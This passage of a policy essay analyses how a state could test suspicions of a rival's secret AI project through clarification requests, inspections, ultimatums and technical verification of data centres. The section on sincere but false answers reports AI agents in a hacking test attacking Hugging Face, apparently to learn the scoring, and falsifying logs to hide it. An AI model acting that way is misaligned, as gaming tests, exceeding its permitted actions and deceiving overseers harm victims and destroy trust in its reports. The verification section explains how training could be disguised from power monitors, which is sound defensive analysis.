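A denial can also be persuasive if lying would seriously harm the speaker. This is less reliable when the stakes are high, because the speaker may lie anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, assured President Kennedy on 18 October 1962 that Soviet help to Cuba was defensive, even though he risked a humiliating exposure, which came within days. A government that expected to finish a decisive AI system might care even less about its reputation.

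True denials fail as well. Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, and Washington dismissed the declaration.

### Forty-eight hours, ten days, sixty days

The fastest standing procedure for questions of this sort is in the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules that the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted. It covers unusual and unscheduled troop activity away from normal bases:

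1. A worried state sends a request that explains its concern and, as far as possible, gives the type and place of the activity.
2. The other state has 48 hours to reply.
3. If the reply does not satisfy the first state, it can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.
4. Either state can also call a meeting of all the members.

Austria and Italy used this procedure in 1991, when fighting broke out in Yugoslavia. Ukraine and others used it repeatedly from 2014. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain the forces massing around Ukraine. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, so Ukraine called a meeting of all the members. Russia did not attend, and it invaded on 24 February.

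Russia invaded after refusing to explain itself, but the refusal was weak evidence of what it would do next. Russia had also skipped a meeting that Ukraine called in April 2021 about an earlier build-up, and no invasion followed that spring. Ukraine's requests did give its partners a public record of Russia's evasions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows more time. Under Article IX, a member that is questioned about its compliance must answer within ten days, with enough information to settle the doubt. The questioner can instead go through the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. The member then again has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for more or have experts examine the available information. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the questioner can seek a special conference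 of all the members.

Governments have argued about how long a country should have to reply. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in March 2018, Britain gave Russia little more than a day to explain how a Russian-developed nerve agent had got there. Russia complained that the convention entitled it to ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within two days, well inside the limit, but mostly asked questions of its own instead of explaining.

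The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, but its members may consult one another. Since 1991, any member has been able to demand a formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days. Cuba obtained the first in 1997, after accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest over the island from an aircraft. The United States said the pilot had made smoke to show his position to another plane. The participants could not establish who was right, partly because so much time had passed. Russia obtained another meeting in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and it ended without agreement.

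These cases probably make the procedures look worse than they are, because newspapers seldom report a question that a government settles quietly with a satisfactory answer. Still, the public record contains few examples of an accused government changing a hostile government's mind by replying. The questions in these cases were about soldiers, poisons and aircraft, and B's answer about a training run would be harder to check than an answer about any of those.

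### A notice that never reached the radar crews

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Duty officers work around the clock, exchanging messages in agreed formats about missile launches, exercises and treaty matters. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Because staff handle messages regularly, they already know how to send, translate and forward one when something goes wrong.

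In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for questions about dangerous cyber incidents too, which is the nearest precedent for asking about an AI system. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived promptly, but Moscow kept denying responsibility, and the link gave Washington no way to test the reply.

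A true and timely explanation can also fail to reach the people who need it within the rival's government. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never got from the foreign ministry to the radar crews. They saw a rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

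Some specialists, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Russia came close to launching anything. But the administrative failure did happen, and it could easily recur with AI. If B told A's trade ministry that a new campus was for weather forecasting, the A analysts studying the campus might never be told. A clarification system needs a named person who must pass each message to the intelligence agencies and the military planners, and regular drills to check whether the messages arrive.

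### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China began high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The idea of an emergency line resurfaced in May 2026, after Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

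At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the line. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version refers to "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two presidents also agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

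Much of the rest was still open in November. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, confirmed the plan for a direct channel and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

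Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*), and Xi called for closer communication to guard against its safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in a written statement. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on the 27th.

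Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, and nothing published so far suggests that it is also for suspicions about a project. The news site Arab48 reported that before the September summit Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected similar incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent breaking into a website in either country was a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divided possible incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks using AI.

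All of these begin with something that has already happened, whereas A is worried about a campus that has harmed nobody. A could still send its question through such a channel, and a trained duty officer at the other end would help. But B would have no known duty to answer. It might also suspect that A was using the question to gather details for export controls, which the United States tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

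The choice of officials creates another risk. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the two governments' first AI dialogue, which was part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Trade officials may be the most able to keep talking when relations are bad, but they would not be choosing targets, so a message to them might have to pass through as many offices as the Norwegian notice did to reach the people who would.

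*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency. The balloon incident of February 2023 supports this recommendation. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a telephone link for years.

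### A sincere answer that is false

Clarification procedures rely on a government knowing what is happening on its own territory, or being able to find out soon. In July 2026 an American AI company did not know what its own systems were doing.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not find until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to the technical report it published in August. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the case, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently largely to learn how the test was scored. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

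If the victim had been a company in another country, its government might have asked Washington on 13 July whether Americans were responsible. A 48-hour rule would have required an answer by 15 July. American officials could have asked every large AI company in good faith, OpenAI could honestly have said that it knew of no such attack, and Washington would have passed on a false denial. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit would have made the answer due on 23 July, three days after OpenAI found out.

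Diplomats have unknowingly given false answers before. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington in 1962, denied that Cuba had offensive missiles because Moscow had not told him about them. His superiors knew, but in the Hugging Face case there may have been several days when nobody could have given the right answer.

Honesty is therefore not enough. Suppose B's government never lies, but would know about a dangerous project on its territory only half the time. If A starts at 70%, a sincere denial should lower *p* only to

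(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 54%

If B would know 90% of the time, the same denial lowers it to 19%. A can learn a lot by asking B which companies it questioned, whether its officials looked at the computers' records themselves, and whether an AI system could have altered those records. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules would make a government's denials more believable and its warnings quicker.

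The comparison with a secret project is inexact. OpenAI failed to notice a few days of behaviour during a test, but a company would hardly overlook months of training a frontier model. B's government could easily know about the training run and still be wrong about what the model can do or is doing at that moment.

### Writing the question about State B's campus

A would learn more by asking who uses the campus, how much of its computing goes to training, and when the company expects to release the model than by asking whether the rival is building a decisive AI system. The rival would probably answer no to that last question, and the denial would be worthless as evidence. A can compare the more specific answers with its own information, and can later check whether the release date was accurate.

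B will learn from the question what A has noticed. If A quotes the intercepted messages about a training run, it will probably lose that source. A can instead base the question on facts that B knows are visible from space, such as the new power substation. It can also ask about two or three other campuses at the same time, so that B cannot tell which one worries A.

A should set two deadlines, perhaps 48 hours for a first reply and ten days for a full one. Demanding a complete answer in two days would push an honest government to guess. The first reply shows that the message reached someone with authority, and lets B say which facts it has not yet confirmed. The first deadline also gives B time to stop anything that is plainly out of control.

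B also needs to be able to correct its answer. If A treats every change in B's account as proof of a lie, officials in B who later discover that their first answer was wrong will be tempted to keep quiet. A could say in the request that it will take a prompt, documented correction as a sign of good faith. Some guilty governments would exploit this offer, so A should check a correction as carefully as the original answer, if necessary by asking to send inspectors.

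## Inspection demands and ultimatums

If State B's explanation does not settle the matter, State A can ask to inspect the campus. B's decision to accept or refuse is itself evidence, and if B accepts, A also gets the inspectors' findings. A can turn the request into an ultimatum by adding a deadline and a threat of force. That may make B more likely to allow the inspection, but it also makes a refusal harder to interpret, since B may be reacting to the threat.

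### What a refusal is worth

Suppose *p* is 20% when A asks for access. A guilty B would refuse 95% of the time. An innocent B would refuse 70% of the time, because the halls hold its companies' trade secrets and perhaps some military data. After a refusal, *p* is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 25%

and after consent it is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 4%

Consent changes the estimate far more than refusal does, even before an inspector has entered the building. The results look very different if innocent governments seldom refuse:

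| How often an innocent B refuses | *p* after refusal | *p* after consent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 4% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 10% | 70% | 1% |

In the last row, a refusal takes A past its 60% strike threshold. This would happen whenever A believed that fewer than about one in six innocent governments would refuse. Nobody has a record of such refusals at AI sites, so any estimate of that share is a guess. An official who argues that B would let inspectors in if it had nothing to hide is assuming, as the last row does, that innocent governments rarely refuse. A's leaders could test that assumption by asking whether they would let B's inspectors into their own best laboratory.

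The table also assumes that a guilty B cannot move the suspicious work elsewhere before the visit. If it could, it might consent half the time. If innocent governments still consented 30% of the time, consent would then raise *p* to 29%.

### The Yinhe, 1993

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking two chemicals to Iran: thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in a 2001 interview that he and his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold" (van Heijst, *Spy vs Spy*, 2018). The intelligence went into the president's daily brief, and word spread that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was planning to stop the ship at sea.

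Some officials wondered whether China was setting them up, while the CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if anyone mentioned it. American diplomats therefore began by asking the Chinese foreign ministry whether selling such a chemical abroad would be illegal. The ministry said it would be, and the ambassador told it about the ship once the ship had left Chinese ports. Beijing could easily have complied by blaming a company for breaking Chinese law, but it replied that the Americans were wrong.

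At first Washington quietly urged China to call the ship home. In early August China made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. American planes and warships followed the ship while diplomats looked for a port that would take it. They negotiated terms that put Saudi officials in charge of a search at the port of Dammam, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). China could accept this more easily than a search by the US Navy, and American experts could still watch.

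Tkacik said that the Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then searched all 600 containers without finding either chemical. On 4 September the State Department admitted this and called the inconvenience "unfortunate". The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages.

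Some American officials still believed the original intelligence and told the Los Angeles Times that the crew must have unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. This was possible, because an inspection in September could not prove what was aboard in July. But Tkacik recalled that customs officers in Singapore had found the containers packed too tightly to open, and that American military observers had watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in Jakarta. If he remembered correctly, the crew had little chance to empty one container and refill it with toys. A's officials should therefore state before an inspection what result would change their minds.

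The political damage outlasted the dispute. According to Tkacik, China answered later American accusations by bringing up the Yinhe. Robert Gates, by then a former CIA director, feared that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious". But such inspections continued. In January 1994 the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* reported that another search in Saudi Arabia had found solid evidence of banned chemicals, this time without a confrontation between Washington and Beijing. The Yinhe search still did little damage compared with what would have followed if the United States had seized the ship by force and found harmless cargo.

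### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri, 1999

In 1998 American officials learned of large-scale digging at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. They suspected that the country was secretly reviving the nuclear weapons programme it had frozen under a 1994 agreement. Satellites could show the digging but not what the tunnels were for.

North Korea first insisted that the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let anyone look, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The United States wanted more than one visit, so that North Korea could not resume work after the inspectors left. The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999, in which Pyongyang dropped its demand for cash and Washington promised a project to help North Korean farmers grow potatoes. A team of 14 Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May. The agreement allowed them to measure and videotape all the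 underground areas at the main complex and to photograph agreed buildings on the surface, according to the Acronym Institute.

They found a large, empty and unfinished tunnel complex. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said there was no basis to conclude that North Korea had broken the 1994 agreement. But he also said that construction had not reached the stage when equipment would be expected, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported, so the empty tunnels were weaker evidence of innocence than they seemed. Their dimensions were more useful evidence, because the State Department concluded that June that they did not suit the kind of plutonium reactor North Korea had built before.

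A second team visited in May 2000 and found conditions unchanged, according to the U.S. State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000). A government in a hurry to build a secret reactor would probably have made progress in a year, though it might have given up the site once the Americans knew about it. Neither visit could rule out weapons work elsewhere in North Korea, which was pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, at around this time.

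Critics in Washington thought the administration had paid for access. The administration insisted that its food aid was humanitarian and separate from the talks, but the Arms Control Association relayed press reports of a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons in exchange for the inspections. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the first visit, worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. GAO, which audits for Congress, reported in *Foreign Assistance* (2000) that the potato project had mixed results.

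The inspection cost far less than a war, even at $300 million. Payment also gives an innocent government a reason to consent, which makes a refusal more informative. But it may encourage a government to dig suspicious tunnels so that it will be paid to open them. More than two months also passed between the agreement and the visit, which is enough time to remove equipment from a tunnel and far more than anyone needs to copy an AI model.

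### Iraq and the inspectors who ran out of time

In November 2002 United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq after nearly four years. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the other inspection team, said the remaining work would take months.

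American officials discounted these results because they thought Iraq was good at hiding weapons. That was a reason to lower their estimate slowly, but they should still have lowered it. If they began 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding any that existed, a search that found nothing should have left them 82% sure. If they thought the inspectors' chance was 80%, it should have left them 64% sure. More months of searching would have raised that chance, making a failure to find weapons stronger evidence that Iraq had none.

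The military timetable did not allow those months. More than 200,000 American troops were waiting in the region, and their commanders wanted to avoid fighting in the summer heat. On 17 March President Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. Iraq did not have the weapons that inspectors were looking for, but by then nothing it showed them could have prevented the war. The invasion began on 20 March.

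### Why an innocent state might stay ambiguous

Saddam had told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models that choice mathematically. In the model, a small power starts without advanced weapons and may invest in developing them. The attempt may fail, and a big power cannot see whether the small one tried or succeeded. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, and the big power decides whether to attack.

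The small power does not know which kind of leader it faces:

- A dove never attacks.
- A hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed, unless new evidence changes the hawk's beliefs.
- An opportunist attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

Opportunists give an unarmed small power a reason to refuse inspectors. Suppose a potential attacker has a 30% chance of being a dove, 30% of being a hawk and 40% of being an opportunist. If inspectors reveal that the small power is unarmed, hawks and opportunists both attack, so the risk is 70%. If everyone knows it is armed, only hawks attack, so the risk is 30%. Openness therefore gives the small power a strong reason to arm. If it admits no inspectors, it faces the same risk of attack, say 50%, whether or not it has weapons. Weapons would then help only in fighting off an attack, which may not be enough reason to acquire them.

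A state that has weapons may refuse inspectors too. The model includes a small chance that the small power is a "crazy" type that might pass weapons to terrorists. If the small power reveals its arsenal, the big power may think it is that type and attack. In this equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), guilty and innocent states both refuse, so a refusal is not evidence of guilt.

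Ambiguity has a drawback in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because opportunists sometimes attack a state that turns out to be armed. The usual case for inspections holds in the model when weapons are so expensive that a small power would not build them even if its weakness were exposed. When arming is cheaper, a tough demand for inspections can make the small power more likely to arm, since it expects the inspectors to expose its weakness.

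The model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, that inspections cost little, and that an attack removes the threat. All three assumptions are doubtful at an AI site. If B has nuclear weapons, it also differs from the model's small power, because it would not be defenceless without a decisive AI system. Still, B's leaders may let A's exaggerated estimate stand because they fear that A would bully them if it learned how far behind they were.

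A government may also have several audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, considers a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other if the state is growing strong. Saddam was in roughly this position, since he wanted Iran to fear his weapons and the United States to tolerate him.

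### When suspicion leads to war

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) summarises another model, in which a state decides whether to make a costly military investment that takes time to take effect, and a rival can attack before then. If the rival could always detect the investment, its threat to attack would be credible, so the state would not invest and there would be no war. War becomes possible when the state could arm in secret and cannot prove that it won't.

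A simplified example shows how detection matters. Suppose B would gain 50 from finishing a secret project and lose 100 if A caught and bombed it. With a chance *d* of being caught, B expects

50(1 − *d*) − 100*d*

which is positive only when *d* is below one-third. If A's intelligence is better than that, B stays out. If it is worse, B is tempted to build, A knows it is tempted, and A may attack on suspicion alone. The victim could be a B that never started.

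In the model, war is more likely when the rival's information is poor and when the expected shift in power is large compared with the losses from attacking. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why Washington invaded Iraq but not North Korea, whose artillery could have devastated South Korea.

The political scientist David Lake objects that poor information and unreliable promises are always present, so they cannot explain why one war happens and another does not. He blames the Iraq War on bias and self-delusion, arguing that Washington did not seek the best information about the cost of war and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. Debs and Monteiro answer that information is poorer and promises are less reliable in some cases than in others. Their model may explain why Iraq was a likely target, but Lake's objection matters more for A's choice of safeguards. A government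 that updates its beliefs badly can go to war even after an inspection has given it good information.

The two models seem to disagree about inspections, since better information prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model but can encourage arming in Baliga and Sjöström's. The difference comes mainly from what happens to a state that proves its innocence. Debs and Monteiro's attacker wants to stop the other side from arming, whereas Baliga and Sjöström include opportunists who attack once they know the other side is weak. B will therefore find it safer to admit inspectors if it trusts A to leave it alone afterwards.

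Good inspections may also leave A with puzzling evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* points out that a more reliable system makes a suspicious finding more credible but also deters cheating, so the cheating was less likely to begin with. Suppose a weak system leaves *p* at 20% and produces a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises *p* to 50%. A better system might lower the starting value of *p* to 5% and produce a finding with a ratio of 10, which would raise *p* only to 34%. A should not treat continuing doubt as proof that the inspections have failed.

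### Seven deadlines for Iran

In the spring of 2025 President Trump gave Iran about two months to agree to a nuclear deal, and talks began in April. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, chiefly by failing for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. The resolution passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The board did not find that Iran was making a bomb, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. American analysts had judged that Iran was not building a bomb, though Trump disputed this.

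Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Trump pointed out that it was day 61. On 19 June he said he would decide within two weeks whether to join in. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites within three days of that statement.

Iran responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, which made its programme harder to check. The United States and Iran resumed formal talks in February 2026, and on 19 February Trump gave Iran "10 to 15 days" to reach a deal, according to National Herald's *Trump gives Iran 10–15 day deadline for nuclear deal*. Iran offered to limit enrichment and accept strict inspections, but the United States insisted on no enrichment and also wanted limits on missiles. The two countries were at war by early March.

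On the morning of 7 April, Trump set another deadline, giving Iran 12 hours to reach an agreement and warning that a whole civilisation would otherwise die that night. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Iran told Egypt within half an hour that it had cut direct contact with American negotiators. Less than 90 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on condition that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Later that month he threatened to resume bombing if there was no long-term agreement by the following Wednesday (The Citizen's *Trump warns of fresh Iran strikes*).

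In May, Trump postponed a strike after Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates asked for more time. He then gave Iran "two or three days", or perhaps until early the next week, according to The Media Line's *President Trump*. By mid-June the United States and Iran had a memorandum of understanding, and Trump threatened to resume bombing unless they reached a final agreement within 60 days. That deadline passed in August with diplomacy stalled (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran 60-day deadline has passed. What does Trump do now?*).

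A deadline tests a rival's intentions only if guilty and innocent governments would respond differently. It is coercion if the rival can avoid harm by giving something up, and cover for a strike if it leads the rival to expect more time than it will get. One deadline can serve more than one of these purposes. The judgments below rest on public behaviour because nobody outside the governments has seen the full planning records.

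| Deadline | What followed | Most likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 days, spring 2025 | Israel attacked on day 61 | Coercion |
| Decision within two weeks, 19 June 2025 | US strikes within three days | Cover, at least in effect |
| 10 to 15 days, February 2026 | War by early March | Coercion during a military build-up |
| 12 hours, 7 April | Ceasefire | Coercion |
| The following Wednesday, April | No deal, and no return to full-scale war by mid-May | Coercion |
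| Two or three days, May | Memorandum by mid-June | Coercion |
| 60 days, June | Expired in August | Coercion, with some elements of a test |

The two-week statement is the strongest candidate for deliberate cover. The Pentagon sent some bombers west over the Pacific as decoys while the real force flew east, so it was certainly trying to mislead observers about the timing. But Trump may not have made his final decision when he spoke, so the statement could have been sincere and still have helped the attack.

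None of the deadlines was a good test. An Iran that wanted only civilian nuclear power might well have refused to give up enrichment and missiles, so its refusal did not show that it wanted a bomb. The 60 days in 2026 allowed more time, but a week after Trump set that deadline, the two sides were making conflicting statements about nuclear inspections, according to The News International's *Trump, Iran at odds over nuclear inspections* (2026). Trump had also said he might resume bombing if he was dissatisfied with how Iran carried out the memorandum (RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'*), and a government cannot know whether it has met such a standard.

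Repeated deadlines also become less credible. By April, European officials and Wall Street traders mostly expected Trump to back down. If B expects the same of A, B's failure to comply may mean only that it thinks A is bluffing. A government also has less reason to negotiate during a deadline period if it has seen an earlier deadline used as cover for an attack before it expired.

### Writing an ultimatum that an innocent state can accept

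In July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Most of its ministers wanted terms that Serbia would reject, and they gave it 48 hours to reply. Serbia accepted nearly everything but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an investigation on its soil. Austria-Hungary broke off relations at once and declared war three days later. Its government had designed the ultimatum to justify a war, so Serbia's answer could not prevent one.

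To help avoid a mistaken strike, A should ask for something an innocent B can do. B cannot prove that it will never build a decisive system, and it would be reluctant to close its AI industry, but it could let a small team visit one campus. A can make this easier by having a third country lead the team, as Saudi Arabia did in the Yinhe inspection, and by promising not to use what the team learns for export controls. A could also offer B a visit to one of A's own sites.

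B also needs enough time. If an innocent government could not arrange a visit within three days, it would miss a three-day deadline about as often as a guilty one, and A would learn almost nothing from a missed deadline. A month might be enough for nearly all innocent governments to comply, so missing that deadline would be much stronger evidence of guilt. As with a clarification request, A could set two deadlines: a few days to agree to a visit and a few weeks for the visit itself. Agreeing on terms before any crisis would allow both deadlines to be shorter.

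A private message lets B give way without humiliation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, a concession that his brother did not want to announce. Privacy also leaves A's leaders freer to accept a good answer. The Media Line reported that Israeli officials thought Trump's public statements in May 2026 had greatly reduced his room for manoeuvre. A public threat would also commit A's leaders, and in Rovner's model this kind of commitment can lead a president to pressure analysts. However, B may take a private threat less seriously.

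The message should also state what counts as compliance and what A will do in return. For example, A could promise in writing to withdraw the threat if inspectors have seen every hall and received the records they asked for by a certain date. Without such a promise, B may fear that agreeing to inspections will only lead to another demand or help A choose where to strike.

Before sending a demand, A's leaders should work out what they would do if B refused. On the first set of figures, a refusal raises *p* to 25%. Bombing would then have an expected loss of 42.5, against 25 for restraint, so A would be threatening the option it calculates to be worse. It might still bomb to protect its reputation. If its leaders thought that backing down would add more than 17.5 to the expected loss from restraint, they would prefer to bomb, although the campus would still be three times as likely to be harmless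 as dangerous. A could avoid this by threatening a penalty it would be willing to impose if *p* were 25%, such as tighter limits on chip sales.

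## What an inspection of an AI data centre could show

Inspectors could learn something from measuring the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, but the look of the servers at State B's campus would tell them very little. State A therefore has to decide before the visit which questions it wants answered, because each needs different evidence:

| Question | From outside | Inside the building | Technical checks |
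|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power is there? | Power supply, cooling plant, chip purchases | Number and type of chips | Registers that track each chip |
| Is it training a model or serving customers? | Very little | Network layout, logs, interviews | Power sensors, re-running declared work |
| How capable is the model? | Products and publications | The developer's own test results | Supervised tests |
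| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Hiring, publications | Code, experiment records, interviews | Software that screens how people use the models |
| Who controls the project? | Ownership records | Contracts, access lists, interviews | None |

Inspectors could count chips with existing methods, and outside evaluators already test models. The power sensors and re-running methods are still limited to laboratory trials, simulations and proposals.

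### Counting the chips

Computing power is the easiest thing to check because it takes up space and gives off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their cooling equipment mainly distinguishes them from other large buildings. At the same ratio, a 300-megawatt campus could run about 300,000 such chips. This estimate is rough because newer chips do more work per watt and some of the halls may be empty.

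Sales records also help, but they make it easier to identify the company that owns the chips than the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. In a separate effort that looked only at large sites, Epoch AI located the buildings that house 15% of them.

Inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips by looking, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. From the count, they could calculate an upper limit on this campus's computing power. The count would not rule out a second campus, and B might be able to link several small sites for one large training run.

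### Training a model or serving customers

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, while serving customers uses a finished model without changing its weights. A large training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips, so the network layout shows whether the campus could do one. It doesn't show whether the campus is doing one, because a network built for training can also serve customers. Logs would show what the chips have been doing, if A could trust them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator being inspected controls the activity counters and clocks on its chips.

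A power meter outside B's control would avoid that problem. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. Their combined power use therefore rises and falls in a steady rhythm, whereas answering customers' requests produces no such pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's supply. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, training disguised this way also needed two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

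These figures come from simulated power traces, and other loads with a similar rhythm cause false alarms. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers.

A sensor on each chip could pick up more. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, then used software to flag anything that differed from that pattern. The software flagged all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An earlier detector, built using examples of training,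 had 98% accuracy but detected only 43% of training when it was disguised in a way those examples did not cover.

The weakness of Kimpson's method is that an operator can teach the software to accept training as normal by secretly training a model while inspectors make the reference recording. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of permitted work left the software completely unable to detect one kind of disguised run, with no sign that anything was wrong. A's inspectors would have to control what the chips were doing during the recording. The trial also used a model with 168 million weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

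Sensors can show that a chip is training, but not which model or on what data. For that, A could check B's training records by repeating part of the work:

1. During training, B saves regular snapshots of the weights and keeps the data and code.
2. B gives A a cryptographic hash of each snapshot. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot but does not reveal its contents.
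3. After the run, A picks some intervals between snapshots at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals. If a result does not match the next snapshot, something in the record is wrong.

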